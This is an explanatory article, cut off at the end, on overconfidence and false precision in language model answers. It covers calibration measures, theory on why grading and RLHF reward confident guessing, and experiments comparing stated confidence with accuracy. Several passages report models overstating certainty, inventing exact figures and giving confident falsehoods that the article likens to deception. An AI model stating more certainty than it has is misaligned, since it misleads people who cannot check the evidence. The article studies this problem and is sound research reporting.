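# Unwarranted confidence and false precision in language model answers

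## What it means for an answer to claim more certainty than it has

Unwarranted confidence is a language model's tendency to present an answer as more certain than the information behind it allows. A model may state a guess as fact, or assign a probability of 95% to claims that turn out to be true half the time. False precision is a form of this problem in which an answer gives a figure, date, range or other detail that is more exact than the evidence supports. Both matter because people who ask chatbots questions often cannot check the evidence themselves, and have little besides the wording of an answer by which to judge how far to rely on it.

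A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, usually from among the most likely, and the model repeats the calculation on the lengthened text. It produces a population figure the same way as any other text, a few digits at a time. Unless the model can search the web or read a file, those digits depend on what it learned in training, and nothing in the procedure shows whether they come from a census table or from a vague resemblance to other towns.

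The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages in developing such a model. Pre-training on a very large amount of data produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage of text. Post-training then turns the base model into the assistant that the public uses, through selected examples, rewards for outputs that people prefer, and rewards for correct solutions in fields such as mathematics and programming. Developers also train some models, known as reasoning models, to write out a long chain of working before the final answer.

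### Four quantities

Suppose someone asks a model for the population of a small town, and the information available to it only supports a figure between 10,000 and 15,000. The model replies, "The population is 12,847." Four separate quantities are relevant to that reply.

Warranted certainty is the degree of confidence that the available information supports. If a population is about equally likely to be any whole number from 10,000 to 15,000, the chance that it is exactly 12,847 is one in 5,001, or 0.02%. The chance that it is "about 12,500", meaning within 500 either way, is about 20%, and the chance that it is somewhere in the full range is close to 100%. The same evidence therefore warrants less certainty when the claim is more detailed.

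Internal confidence is how sure the model appears to be, judging by its token probabilities, its hidden activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each token), or the agreement among its repeated answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses agreement, defining internal confidence in a claim as the rate at which new answers to the same question do not contradict it. If the model answers the town question 100 times and 30 of the answers give 12,847, its internal confidence in that figure is about 30%.

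Token probabilities can be a misleading measure of how sure a model is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared them with the confidence that GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models stated in words, and found that the token probabilities tended to be higher. The researchers also ran into a problem with step-by-step working. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, that sentence biases the probability of the token "C" in the final answer, so the probability is no longer a clean measure of how sure the model was.

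Stated confidence is how sure the answer sounds. A model can give a number ("I am 90% sure"), weaken a claim with a hedge such as "probably", strengthen it with "certainly", or simply assert it, which most readers will take as nearly full confidence. Words express confidence imprecisely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and machines express doubt, cites studies in which "possible" meant anything from 17% to 89%. The precision of a figure also conveys confidence. People generally read a round number as approximate and a non-round one as exact, so "12,847" suggests that somebody counted. A single sentence can also mix levels of confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the example of a response that calls Obama an American politician, "possibly born in 1961", which is firm about the profession and tentative about the year. Researchers in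 this area therefore score the confidence of each claim separately.

Accuracy is whether the answer is correct or, for many answers, the share that are correct. For the reply about the town, warranted certainty is 0.02%, internal confidence is 30%, stated confidence is close to 100%, and accuracy is unknown until someone finds the census.

### Calibration and faithful expression

Calibration compares stated confidence with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it labels 80% certain are correct. Faithful expression compares stated confidence with the model's internal confidence, regardless of whether the answer is correct.

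*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that developers should aim for faithful expression alongside their efforts to make models more knowledgeable, mainly because faithfulness is more feasible. A model only has to put into words a signal already present in its computation to be faithful, whereas being right about the world requires it to separate its true answers from its false ones, which Yona, Geva and Matias suspect models lack the means to do perfectly. They add that calibration describes a batch of answers, while a faithful hedge tells the reader something about the particular answer they are reading.

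But faithful expression is a lenient standard, because it compares a model's stated confidence with the model's own sampling behaviour and not with the evidence. A model that wrote "I am about 30% sure that it is 12,847" would meet the standard exactly, yet it would claim some 1,500 times as much certainty as the evidence about the town supports. If training had fixed a wrong figure so firmly that all 100 answers repeated it, the faithful reply would state that figure without hedging. Yona and colleagues accept this, and they call such cases "honest mistakes" and hold that only better knowledge can remove them.

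### Putting numbers on the gap

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, often in ten equal steps from 0 to 100%. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share correct, and then they average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

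Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total number of answers. Overconfidence is a simpler measure, equal to the mean confidence across all answers minus the share that are correct.

If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and 70 are correct, its overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy) and its expected calibration error (ECE) are both 20 points. If it gives another 100 answers at 50% confidence and 70 are again correct, mean confidence and accuracy over all 200 answers are both 70%, so overconfidence falls to zero. ECE stays at 20 points because it ignores the direction of each gap. A model with low overconfidence can therefore still be far too confident on some questions and not confident enough on others, while ECE alone does not show which way a model errs.

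Neither number shows whether the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. A model that attached 70% to every one of the 200 answers would have an ECE of zero, but its reader would not know which 60 to distrust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point and uses the Brier score alongside ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The model that always gives 70% scores 0.21, where 0 would be perfect. Failing to separate good answers from bad has practical consequences. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong a quarter of the time, and found that cutting its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also meant discarding 52% of the correct ones.

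Michael and colleagues asked eleven models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to state a probability for their answers. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, an overconfidence of 9 points. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of short factual questions from many languages and cultures, found much larger gaps in newer models. Even when they reported more than 90% confidence, most were right only 20 to 50% of the time. GPT-5.2 was the only model the paper described as reasonably calibrated, and its ECE was still 34 points. The two tests used different questions, and Michael and colleagues found that overconfidence grows as questions get harder, so these results don't show that newer models are worse.

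All these figures use accuracy as a stand-in for warranted certainty, which researchers can seldom calculate. They can calculate it for LifeEval, a question set that Michael and colleagues built. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within a set number of years, from one to twenty, of the true age. US government life tables supply the actual probability for any such guess, so the researchers could compare the model's stated confidence with what the information warranted.

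### One question, five kinds of answer

The town question can also show the patterns of unwarranted confidence, a sound answer, and a habit that people easily mistake for caution.

| Pattern | Reply to "What is the town's population?" |
|---|---|
| Matched answer | "Probably between 10,000 and 15,000. I have no exact count." |
| False precision | "The population is 12,847." |
| Acknowledge-then-answer | "I have no census data. The population is 12,847." |
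| Correction loop | "The population is 12,847. Correction: it is 11,320. No, that is wrong too. It is 13,905." |
| Hedging | "Figures vary and depend on many factors." |

The matched answer gives the reader everything the evidence supports and stops there. (A range can be too narrow as well, which researchers check by counting how often stated ranges contain the true value.)

An answer with false precision can still be useful. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "overcommitment" for responses that are broadly right but attach an unsupported date or exact number to the right event or trend. In the paper's example, the evidence shows that the parties signed an agreement in Geneva but does not establish the year that the draft answer gives. The paper proposes making the claim less specific, keeping Geneva and dropping the year, because refusing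 to answer would lose the part that is true. Psychologists use a similar word, "overprecision", for the broader fault of being too sure that one knows the truth, at any level of detail.

An acknowledge-then-answer reply includes a statement that information is missing, then gives an answer as if nothing were missing. The statement about the census is correct, but it doesn't affect the figure that follows. A coherent reply would have reflected the missing data in the second sentence, for instance with "so I can only put it between 10,000 and 15,000".

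A correction loop is a response that commits to an answer, retracts it and commits again, often repeatedly. Changing an answer once, after finding a slip, is good practice. The reply in the table is a problem because it states each new figure with the same assurance as the last, though no new information arrives between them. Even without seeing the census, a reader can tell that at most one of the three figures is right, because a town has only one population at a given date. The reply therefore makes three assertions at close to 100% confidence with at most 33% accuracy, an overconfidence of about 67 points or more.

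The hedging reply errs in the opposite direction, because it omits a usable range that the evidence supports. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) counts a model as unfaithful both when it hedges a claim it is internally certain of and when it fails to hedge one it is not certain of. A model that hedged every reply to the same degree would sound modest, but its hedges would carry no information.

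### What a single answer can show

If the census does put the town at 12,847, the flat reply is correct, but it still claimed far more than the evidence allowed. If the population is instead 15,400, the matched answer is wrong, but "probably" left room for that, and a reader should expect an occasional miss. Neither outcome settles whether the model is overconfident. Testing it on 1,000 such towns would soon make this clear, because exact figures drawn from ranges that wide would be right less than once on average. This is why most of the evidence on overconfidence comes from large sets of questions with known answers.

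Some faults are visible in a single answer. An answer contradicts itself when it contains a correction loop or, less obviously, when an exact number follows an admission that data is missing. A reader who knows exactly what evidence the model had can also spot false precision in one answer, such as a year in the summary of a document that gives none.

A model can be wrong without being overconfident, as when it offers a wrong answer as a guess. For this reason, Yona and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination", the common name for a model's false statements, for errors delivered with confidence. Measuring overconfidence therefore requires knowing how often a model hedges as well as how often it is wrong, and Ulmer and colleagues describe a test that reported both. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong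 67% of the time, hedged only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged response was wrong, about 60% of its responses were both wrong and unhedged.

Lying, unlike overconfidence, requires intent. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, describes lying as making "intentionally untrue statements" or deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. If all of a model's internal signals favour 12,847 and that number is wrong, the model is mistaken but not lying when it writes it. It is harder to classify a model that gives a different figure each time someone asks but states each one without qualification. Ulmer and colleagues remark that confident falsehoods of this kind resemble human strategies of deception, and OpenAI places the duty to clarify uncertainty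 under the same heading as the ban on lying. But a gap between internal and stated confidence is not by itself evidence of intent, since a model that has learned to write in an assured tone on every subject would produce the same gap.

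## Theory: why training and grading reward a confident guess

The most developed explanation of confident guessing comes from learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a system can learn from a limited number of examples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining leaves a model with errors about rare facts even if every sentence in its training data is true. It also argues that guessing survives later training because developers' tests give a guess more credit than "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature* in April 2026, keeps the argument and adds experiments on newer models. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. The mathematics in both versions counts any plausible falsehood as a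 hallucination, whatever tone the model gives it.

### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

A model trained only on true statements could avoid false ones by answering every question with "I don't know" or by only reciting sentences from its training data. Either approach would make it a poor model of language, however, and pretraining discourages both because it rewards a model for giving high probability to the whole range of text that people write.

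The proof compares writing with an easier task. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half drawn at random from all the plausible false ones. The task, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid", is to sort the true from the false. Any language model can do it after a fashion. If there are |E| plausible false statements, the researchers count a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They then prove that

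error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration.

The factor of two arises because a false statement that the model rates above the cut-off makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. When the model instead rates true statements below the cut-off, the probability they should have received goes to other statements. If the model's total probability for low-rated statements is about right, and few true statements are among them, most of the missing probability goes to false ones.

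For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the correct date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, at least 19% of the birthday statements it writes will be false.

The term δ is small after pretraining. If the model gave its high-rated statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling their probabilities by a constant would improve its training score, so training should remove the discrepancy. A small δ is a weaker condition than a low expected calibration error because it involves only one cut-off. It also concerns how often the model produces a piece of text, not the confidence the model states. The theorem implies that a model that never errs must be miscalibrated in the first of these senses. For example, a model that writes "I don't know" for every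 birthday it has not learned departs from the patterns of its training data, which increases δ, but the confidence it states could still match its accuracy perfectly.

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and Vempala had already shown in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibrated models must get some of these facts wrong, and the 2025 paper extends the result to questions and "I don't know" replies. It relies on an estimate that Alan Turing devised. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species recorded only once, the next bird has about a one-in-five chance of being a new species. By the same reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

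The 20% figure is approximate because the full bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this correction is nearly 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to about 8%. With a billion, it is about half a point, which leaves about 19.5%.

Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not solve the problem. People write those words when they themselves lack a fact. A model that imitates them will write the words about as often as they do, largely regardless of which birthdays it has failed to learn.

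The pattern of errors partly fits the theory. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, since these appear often in training data, and Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between one-off facts, calibration and errors. Invented references fit less well. Language models are notorious for them, even though authors publicise their books and articles, so most titles appear many times. The researchers suggest that the network stores titles badly, which is a different cause from rarity in the training data. Letter-counting also fits less well. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. The bound is therefore a minimum for one kind of error, and *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on the same framework, notes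 that other kinds would add to the total.

### Why guessing survives post-training

The theorem still allows a finished assistant to avoid errors. A program that used a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, also states that models can avoid errors by abstaining. The remaining question is why post-trained models so often guess instead.

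Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that is 30% sure of an answer averages 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing still averages more when the model is only 1% sure, so abstaining is never the best choice under this grading.

Most prominent tests work this way. Of ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, an unhelpful reply may earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, and a fair reply with factual errors 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose among training data, methods and finished models, so the tests shape models even when nobody trains on them directly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the research, Vempala argues that post-training also worsens the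 problem by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

Two OpenAI models show what a leaderboard would miss. The researchers ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini wins, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

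This half of the theory is an argument about incentives. Neither version of the paper includes an experiment comparing a model trained on right-or-wrong grades with one trained on grades that punish errors. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, which suggests that developers can resist the pressure, and the *Nature* version acknowledges that hallucination rates have dropped substantially since the early models.

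### Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. The test-setter picks a threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t sure. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

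p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For the model that is 30% sure, a threshold of 0.75 makes the penalty 3 points, and the guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The preprint gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which is a slip; the *Nature* version has 3.)

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score if 30% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
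| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Such a penalty shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold. To learn how sure a model is, evaluators have to ask for a probability and score it so that the model does best by reporting its actual confidence. Statisticians call such a scoring method a proper scoring rule.

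The standard example is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If a model assigns probability p to its answer being right and states q, its expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero only when q equals p. When p is 30%, the expected score is 0.21 if the model states 30%, 0.57 if it states 90%, and 0.70 if it states 100%. If the score used the absolute difference without squaring it, the same model would have an expected score of 0.42 for stating 30% and 0.30 for stating 0%, so it would do better by exaggerating.

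Pretraining scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text, which is a proper scoring rule. This is the main theoretical reason to expect base models to be calibrated. Right-or-wrong grading ignores stated confidence, so it doesn't penalize a model for claiming 100% confidence. Some researchers now add a Brier-type term to the training reward.

A good calibration score doesn't show that a model answers correctly. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gets every question wrong, and gives each answer 0% confidence, has a calibration error of zero. Its Brier score would also be perfect. Any grading scheme built on these measures therefore also has to reward correct answers.

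### Would penalties make models too quiet?

A model that abstains to avoid errors may also withhold correct answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, about half of the correct answers were lost this way. Kalai and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they tested a simple safeguard on four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the reply became "I don't know". Errors fell for every model, but so did accuracy.

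The researchers reply that a test should state its penalty for errors and should use several penalties, including zero. When errors carry no penalty, a model that declines to answer scores zero, so always refusing cannot win across the range of penalties. A good model would guess when told to guess and hold back when told that errors are heavily penalized. The researchers repeated the experiment with the scoring rule written into each question. The table gives accuracy with no rule stated, and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

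| Model | No rule stated | No rule, with safeguard | Told to guess | Told to guess, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 71% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 50% | 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 49% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 46% | 47% |

The safeguard no longer lowers accuracy in the last column, partly because the researchers changed it when the model was told to guess. They replaced the agreement check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers, so the safeguard could no longer produce an "I don't know". The safeguard also raised scores when the question stated a penalty, which is a more informative result.

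GPT-5-mini is better evidence that a model can abstain without losing what it knows. When it was told to guess, the share of questions it left unanswered fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, while its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so most of its earlier abstentions were justified.

The reply is persuasive for tests, where the examiner can announce the rules. But Kalai and colleagues concede that people using a chatbot rarely say how sure they want it to be, so somebody still has to choose a confidence threshold for ordinary conversation. Some newer leaderboards and developers' reports penalise errors without telling the model. For instance, a "net score" that subtracts one point per error favours guessing whenever the model is more than 50% sure. The researchers think this kind of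 scoring is better than no penalty but wrong for many uses, because a mistake about an elevator's capacity matters more than a mistake about an acronym.

The same experiment also shows a limit of the incentive theory. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering nothing. A strategic test-taker that judged its own chances well would have avoided this, because it could always answer "I don't know." Either the models kept guessing out of habit after the incentive was gone, or they overrated their chances, and the scores do not show which.

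### Reward models that prefer confidence

Accuracy tests give "I'd guess 1987" and "It was definitely 1987" the same mark, so they cannot explain an assured tone. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common part of post-training, may be a second cause of unwarranted confidence. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate "reward model" to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, the assistant will learn to sound confident.

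*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models for this bias. In one comparison, the researchers attached either a high or a low confidence score to the same response and checked which version the reward model scored higher, so the quality of the answer could not explain a difference. Every reward model in the study tended to favour the high-confidence version, though the strength of the bias varied. The researchers also compared assistants before and after RLHF on five question sets, covering counting objects, school mathematics, professional knowledge, science and common misconceptions. The RLHF-trained models consistently overstated their confidence on all five.

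The paired comparison is good evidence that the bias exists in the judge. It is weaker evidence of how much of an assistant's overconfidence comes from that judge, because RLHF changes many things at once. It is a reasonable guess that the bias extends to words like "certainly", but the comparison tested only numerical confidence scores.

The best-known sign that post-training can damage calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted the probability the model gave to options A to D on multiple-choice questions against how often those options were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint the curves to support their claim that pretraining produces calibration and later training can undo it.

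Right-or-wrong rewards could cause such a change even with an unbiased reward model. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and these are accurate. If it picks options at those rates, it will be right 34% of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09). If it always picks the first, it will be right 40% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the first option's probability towards 100%, although that option is right only 40% of the time. The model's internal confidence would then be inflated too, and an assistant that reported it faithfully would sound certain.

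GPT-4's curves describe one model from 2023, and they show token probabilities rather than stated confidence. Researchers have since compared base and post-trained models in a set of 30. For stated confidence, the *Nature* version reports calibration errors above 70% for most models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The results apparently date from around mid-2025. They show a large problem in finished assistants, but without base models for comparison, they don't show which stage of training produced it.

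### Needless digits and idle admissions

The theory explains false precision only where the marking scheme requires an exact answer. Kalai and colleagues observe that a bluffing student writes "September 30" where "Sometime in autumn" would be honest, and a test that demands an exact date gives the honest reply no credit. The town whose population lies between 10,000 and 15,000 is an extreme case. If only the exact count earns a point, "12,847" earns 0.0002 points on average and the range earns zero, so guessing scores slightly better. If the grader accepts any true statement, the range earns close to a full point, and the theory predicts that a model would learn to give it. Imitation probably also contributes to false precision, since reference works usually print populations to the last digit.

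The mathematics goes no further because it covers only correct answers, errors and abstentions. A figure that is off by ten people counts as no better than one that is off by a million. Kalai and colleagues call this a "false trichotomy" and leave degrees of uncertainty to later work. They also doubt that stating exact probabilities would always help, and give "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th" as an example of the unnatural result.

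The theory explains even less about a reply that admits ignorance and then answers anyway. Right-or-wrong grading gives "I have no census data. The population is 12,847" the same mark as the figure alone. This explains why a model gives the figure and why the admission doesn't lower its score, but not why the model includes the admission. Human raters who like answers to sound candid could be the reason, though neither version of the paper tests for that. Under the proposed penalties, the admission would still earn nothing and a wrong figure would lose points, so a model that acted on its admission would leave the figure out.

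## Experiments comparing stated confidence with accuracy

If training rewards a right answer equally no matter how confidently the model states it, training does little to teach the model how much confidence to express. To test how well stated confidence matches accuracy, researchers ask a model hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, and ask it how likely each of its answers is to be right. They then compare the stated confidence with the share of right answers.

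Michael and colleagues applied this design to eleven models from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing in advance to particular analyses so that they could not pick the most striking ones afterwards. For multiple-choice questions, they prompted each model to reason briefly, choose an answer and state a probability for every option. If the probabilities did not add up to 100%, they rescaled them.

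Users rarely ask a model to state its confidence as a number, so the design measures something absent from most conversations. It can also discard expressions of uncertainty that a user would see. In 54 cases a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", and the researchers excluded these replies because their plan had no rule for scoring them.

### Too sure on hard questions, too unsure on easy ones

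The overall averages in this study, 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, combine overconfidence and underconfidence. On reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, GPT-o3 got 98% right but stated 76% confidence on average. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the law school equivalent, GPT-4o got 36% right but stated 86% confidence. Difficulty depends on the model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of the same puzzles right and stated 98% confidence.

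Those question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. LifeEval, the set about ages at death, varies only the difficulty by keeping the question the same and widening the permitted error from one year to twenty. When a guess had to fall within one year of the true age, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability according to life tables was 9.6%. When it had to fall within twenty years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%.

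Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues say the simplest explanation is regression to the mean. A model can judge only roughly how hard a question is, so its confidence changes too little with difficulty and stays near its usual level. Between the hardest and easiest LifeEval questions, the actual probability rose by 82 points and stated confidence by only 46. A model whose confidence varies this little will be overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest, even if it has no general bias towards certainty.

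An overall figure such as 9 points of overconfidence therefore depends heavily on which questions are asked. If a straight line joins the two LifeEval results, the models are overconfident when the actual probability is below about 66% and underconfident when it is above that. A test with easier questions might have found no overconfidence. However, the researchers do not think regression explains everything. They suggest that models, like people, are also unaware of some of the relevant knowledge they lack, and so cannot allow for it.

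### Whether working through a problem helps

LifeEval also revealed a large difference between the five models that their developers market as reasoning models and the six ordinary chat models.

| LifeEval average | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual probability that the guess was close enough | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
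| Correlation of confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Both groups guessed ages about equally well, and even perfect guesses would have scored only 56.8%. The difference therefore comes almost entirely from how sure the models claimed to be.

Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every response for signs of memorization, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from GPT-o3. Memorization cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no signs of it but still had an ECE of only 4 points. The chat group also included small or older models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 3, so size and age may account for part of the gap.

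*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six question sets. The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, an ordinary Qwen2.5 model got 72% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 13 points. A reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 got 73% right with an ECE of 4 points, so extra knowledge cannot explain the improvement.

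To find out what affected calibration, the researchers stopped the models' reasoning at successive points and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning models reasoned for longer, but ordinary models showed no such trend. Calibration got worse when the researchers removed the steps in which a model explored alternatives or revised something it had written. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt demonstrated this kind of reasoning. Prompting a model to reason about its own confidence helped much less.

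Yoon and colleagues also compared Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, which should be the cleanest test because the model itself does not change, but the results need checking. Their tables give Qwen3 in thinking mode exactly the same scores as QwQ, a different model, on all six question sets, which looks like a copying error.

Reasoning does not ensure good calibration on every kind of question either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence on LifeEval was within half a point of the actual probability, but on the true-or-false trivia questions in the study by Michael and colleagues, it stated 99% confidence and got 85% right. A likely reason is that difficulty is easier to judge on LifeEval, where a one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a twenty-year one, than on trivia questions, where a false memory may look just like a true one.

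The training that produces reasoning models may also worsen calibration. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites studies in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. Both findings could be true, because extra reasoning may improve a model's estimate of its chances of being right, while rewarding only correct answers during training may raise its confidence.

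### Looking back on its own performance

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether chatbots can tell when a test has gone badly, as people often can. In three of its five studies, people and chatbots tried a few practice questions, predicted their score on the main round, completed it without being told which answers were right, and then estimated their score again. Each chatbot went through the procedure 30 or 100 times. The table shows the averages for a Pictionary-style game of 20 sketches and a quiz of 30 questions about an unnamed university.

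| Task and participant | Actual score | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches: people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Quiz: people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| Quiz: ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Quiz: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| Quiz: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
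| Quiz: Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised fewer than one of 20 sketches, then raised its estimate of its score to more than 14. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's news story about the research, Bittel reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. However, Claude Haiku 3.5 lowered its estimate in both of the studies that included it. On a separate set of 22 trivia questions, people got 11.5 right but lowered their estimate from 11.2 to 9.7, which made them underconfident. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got 16.2 of those questions right, so it was justified in raising its estimate from 14.1 to 15.1. Still, eight of the ten chatbot estimates across the three studies went up, and most of those were already too high.

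Even with a good estimate of the total, a user would not know which answers to doubt. When Cash and colleagues compared right and wrong answers in the university quiz, the right answer had the higher confidence only 52 to 58% of the time, depending on the chatbot, where 50% would be chance. People did no better, at 52%. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* describes a similar weakness on a professional exam. GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 8 or more to 165 of its 166 right answers, but also to 67 of its 71 wrong ones.

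### Confidence under opposing arguments

Debates let researchers detect overconfidence without knowing who deserved to win. If only one side can win, the two sides' chances must add to 100%, so two well-calibrated debaters should average 50%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on six policy questions. After each of three rounds, every model privately stated its chance of winning.

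The models' average confidence that they would win began at 72.9% and rose to 83.3% by the final round, after each side had read and answered the other's arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both models ended by claiming at least a 75% chance of winning. When models debated copies of themselves, average confidence still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the instructions stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence began at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%.

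Some of this overconfidence may come from playing the role of a debater. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average, although their estimates varied far more than the models' did. The rise in confidence during the debate is harder to justify, since each model had seen its opponent's case and the average should have been 50%.

The debates also limit what we can conclude from the tests of reasoning models. Prasad and Nguyen did not find that reasoning models were less overconfident. QwQ, which had an ECE of only 6 points on TriviaQA in the tests by Yoon and colleagues, began its debates with 79% confidence, among the highest of the ten models. Working through a factual question may help a model find reasons to doubt its answer, while preparing one side of a debate mostly gives it reasons to be confident.

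### Trusting an answer because it looks like its own

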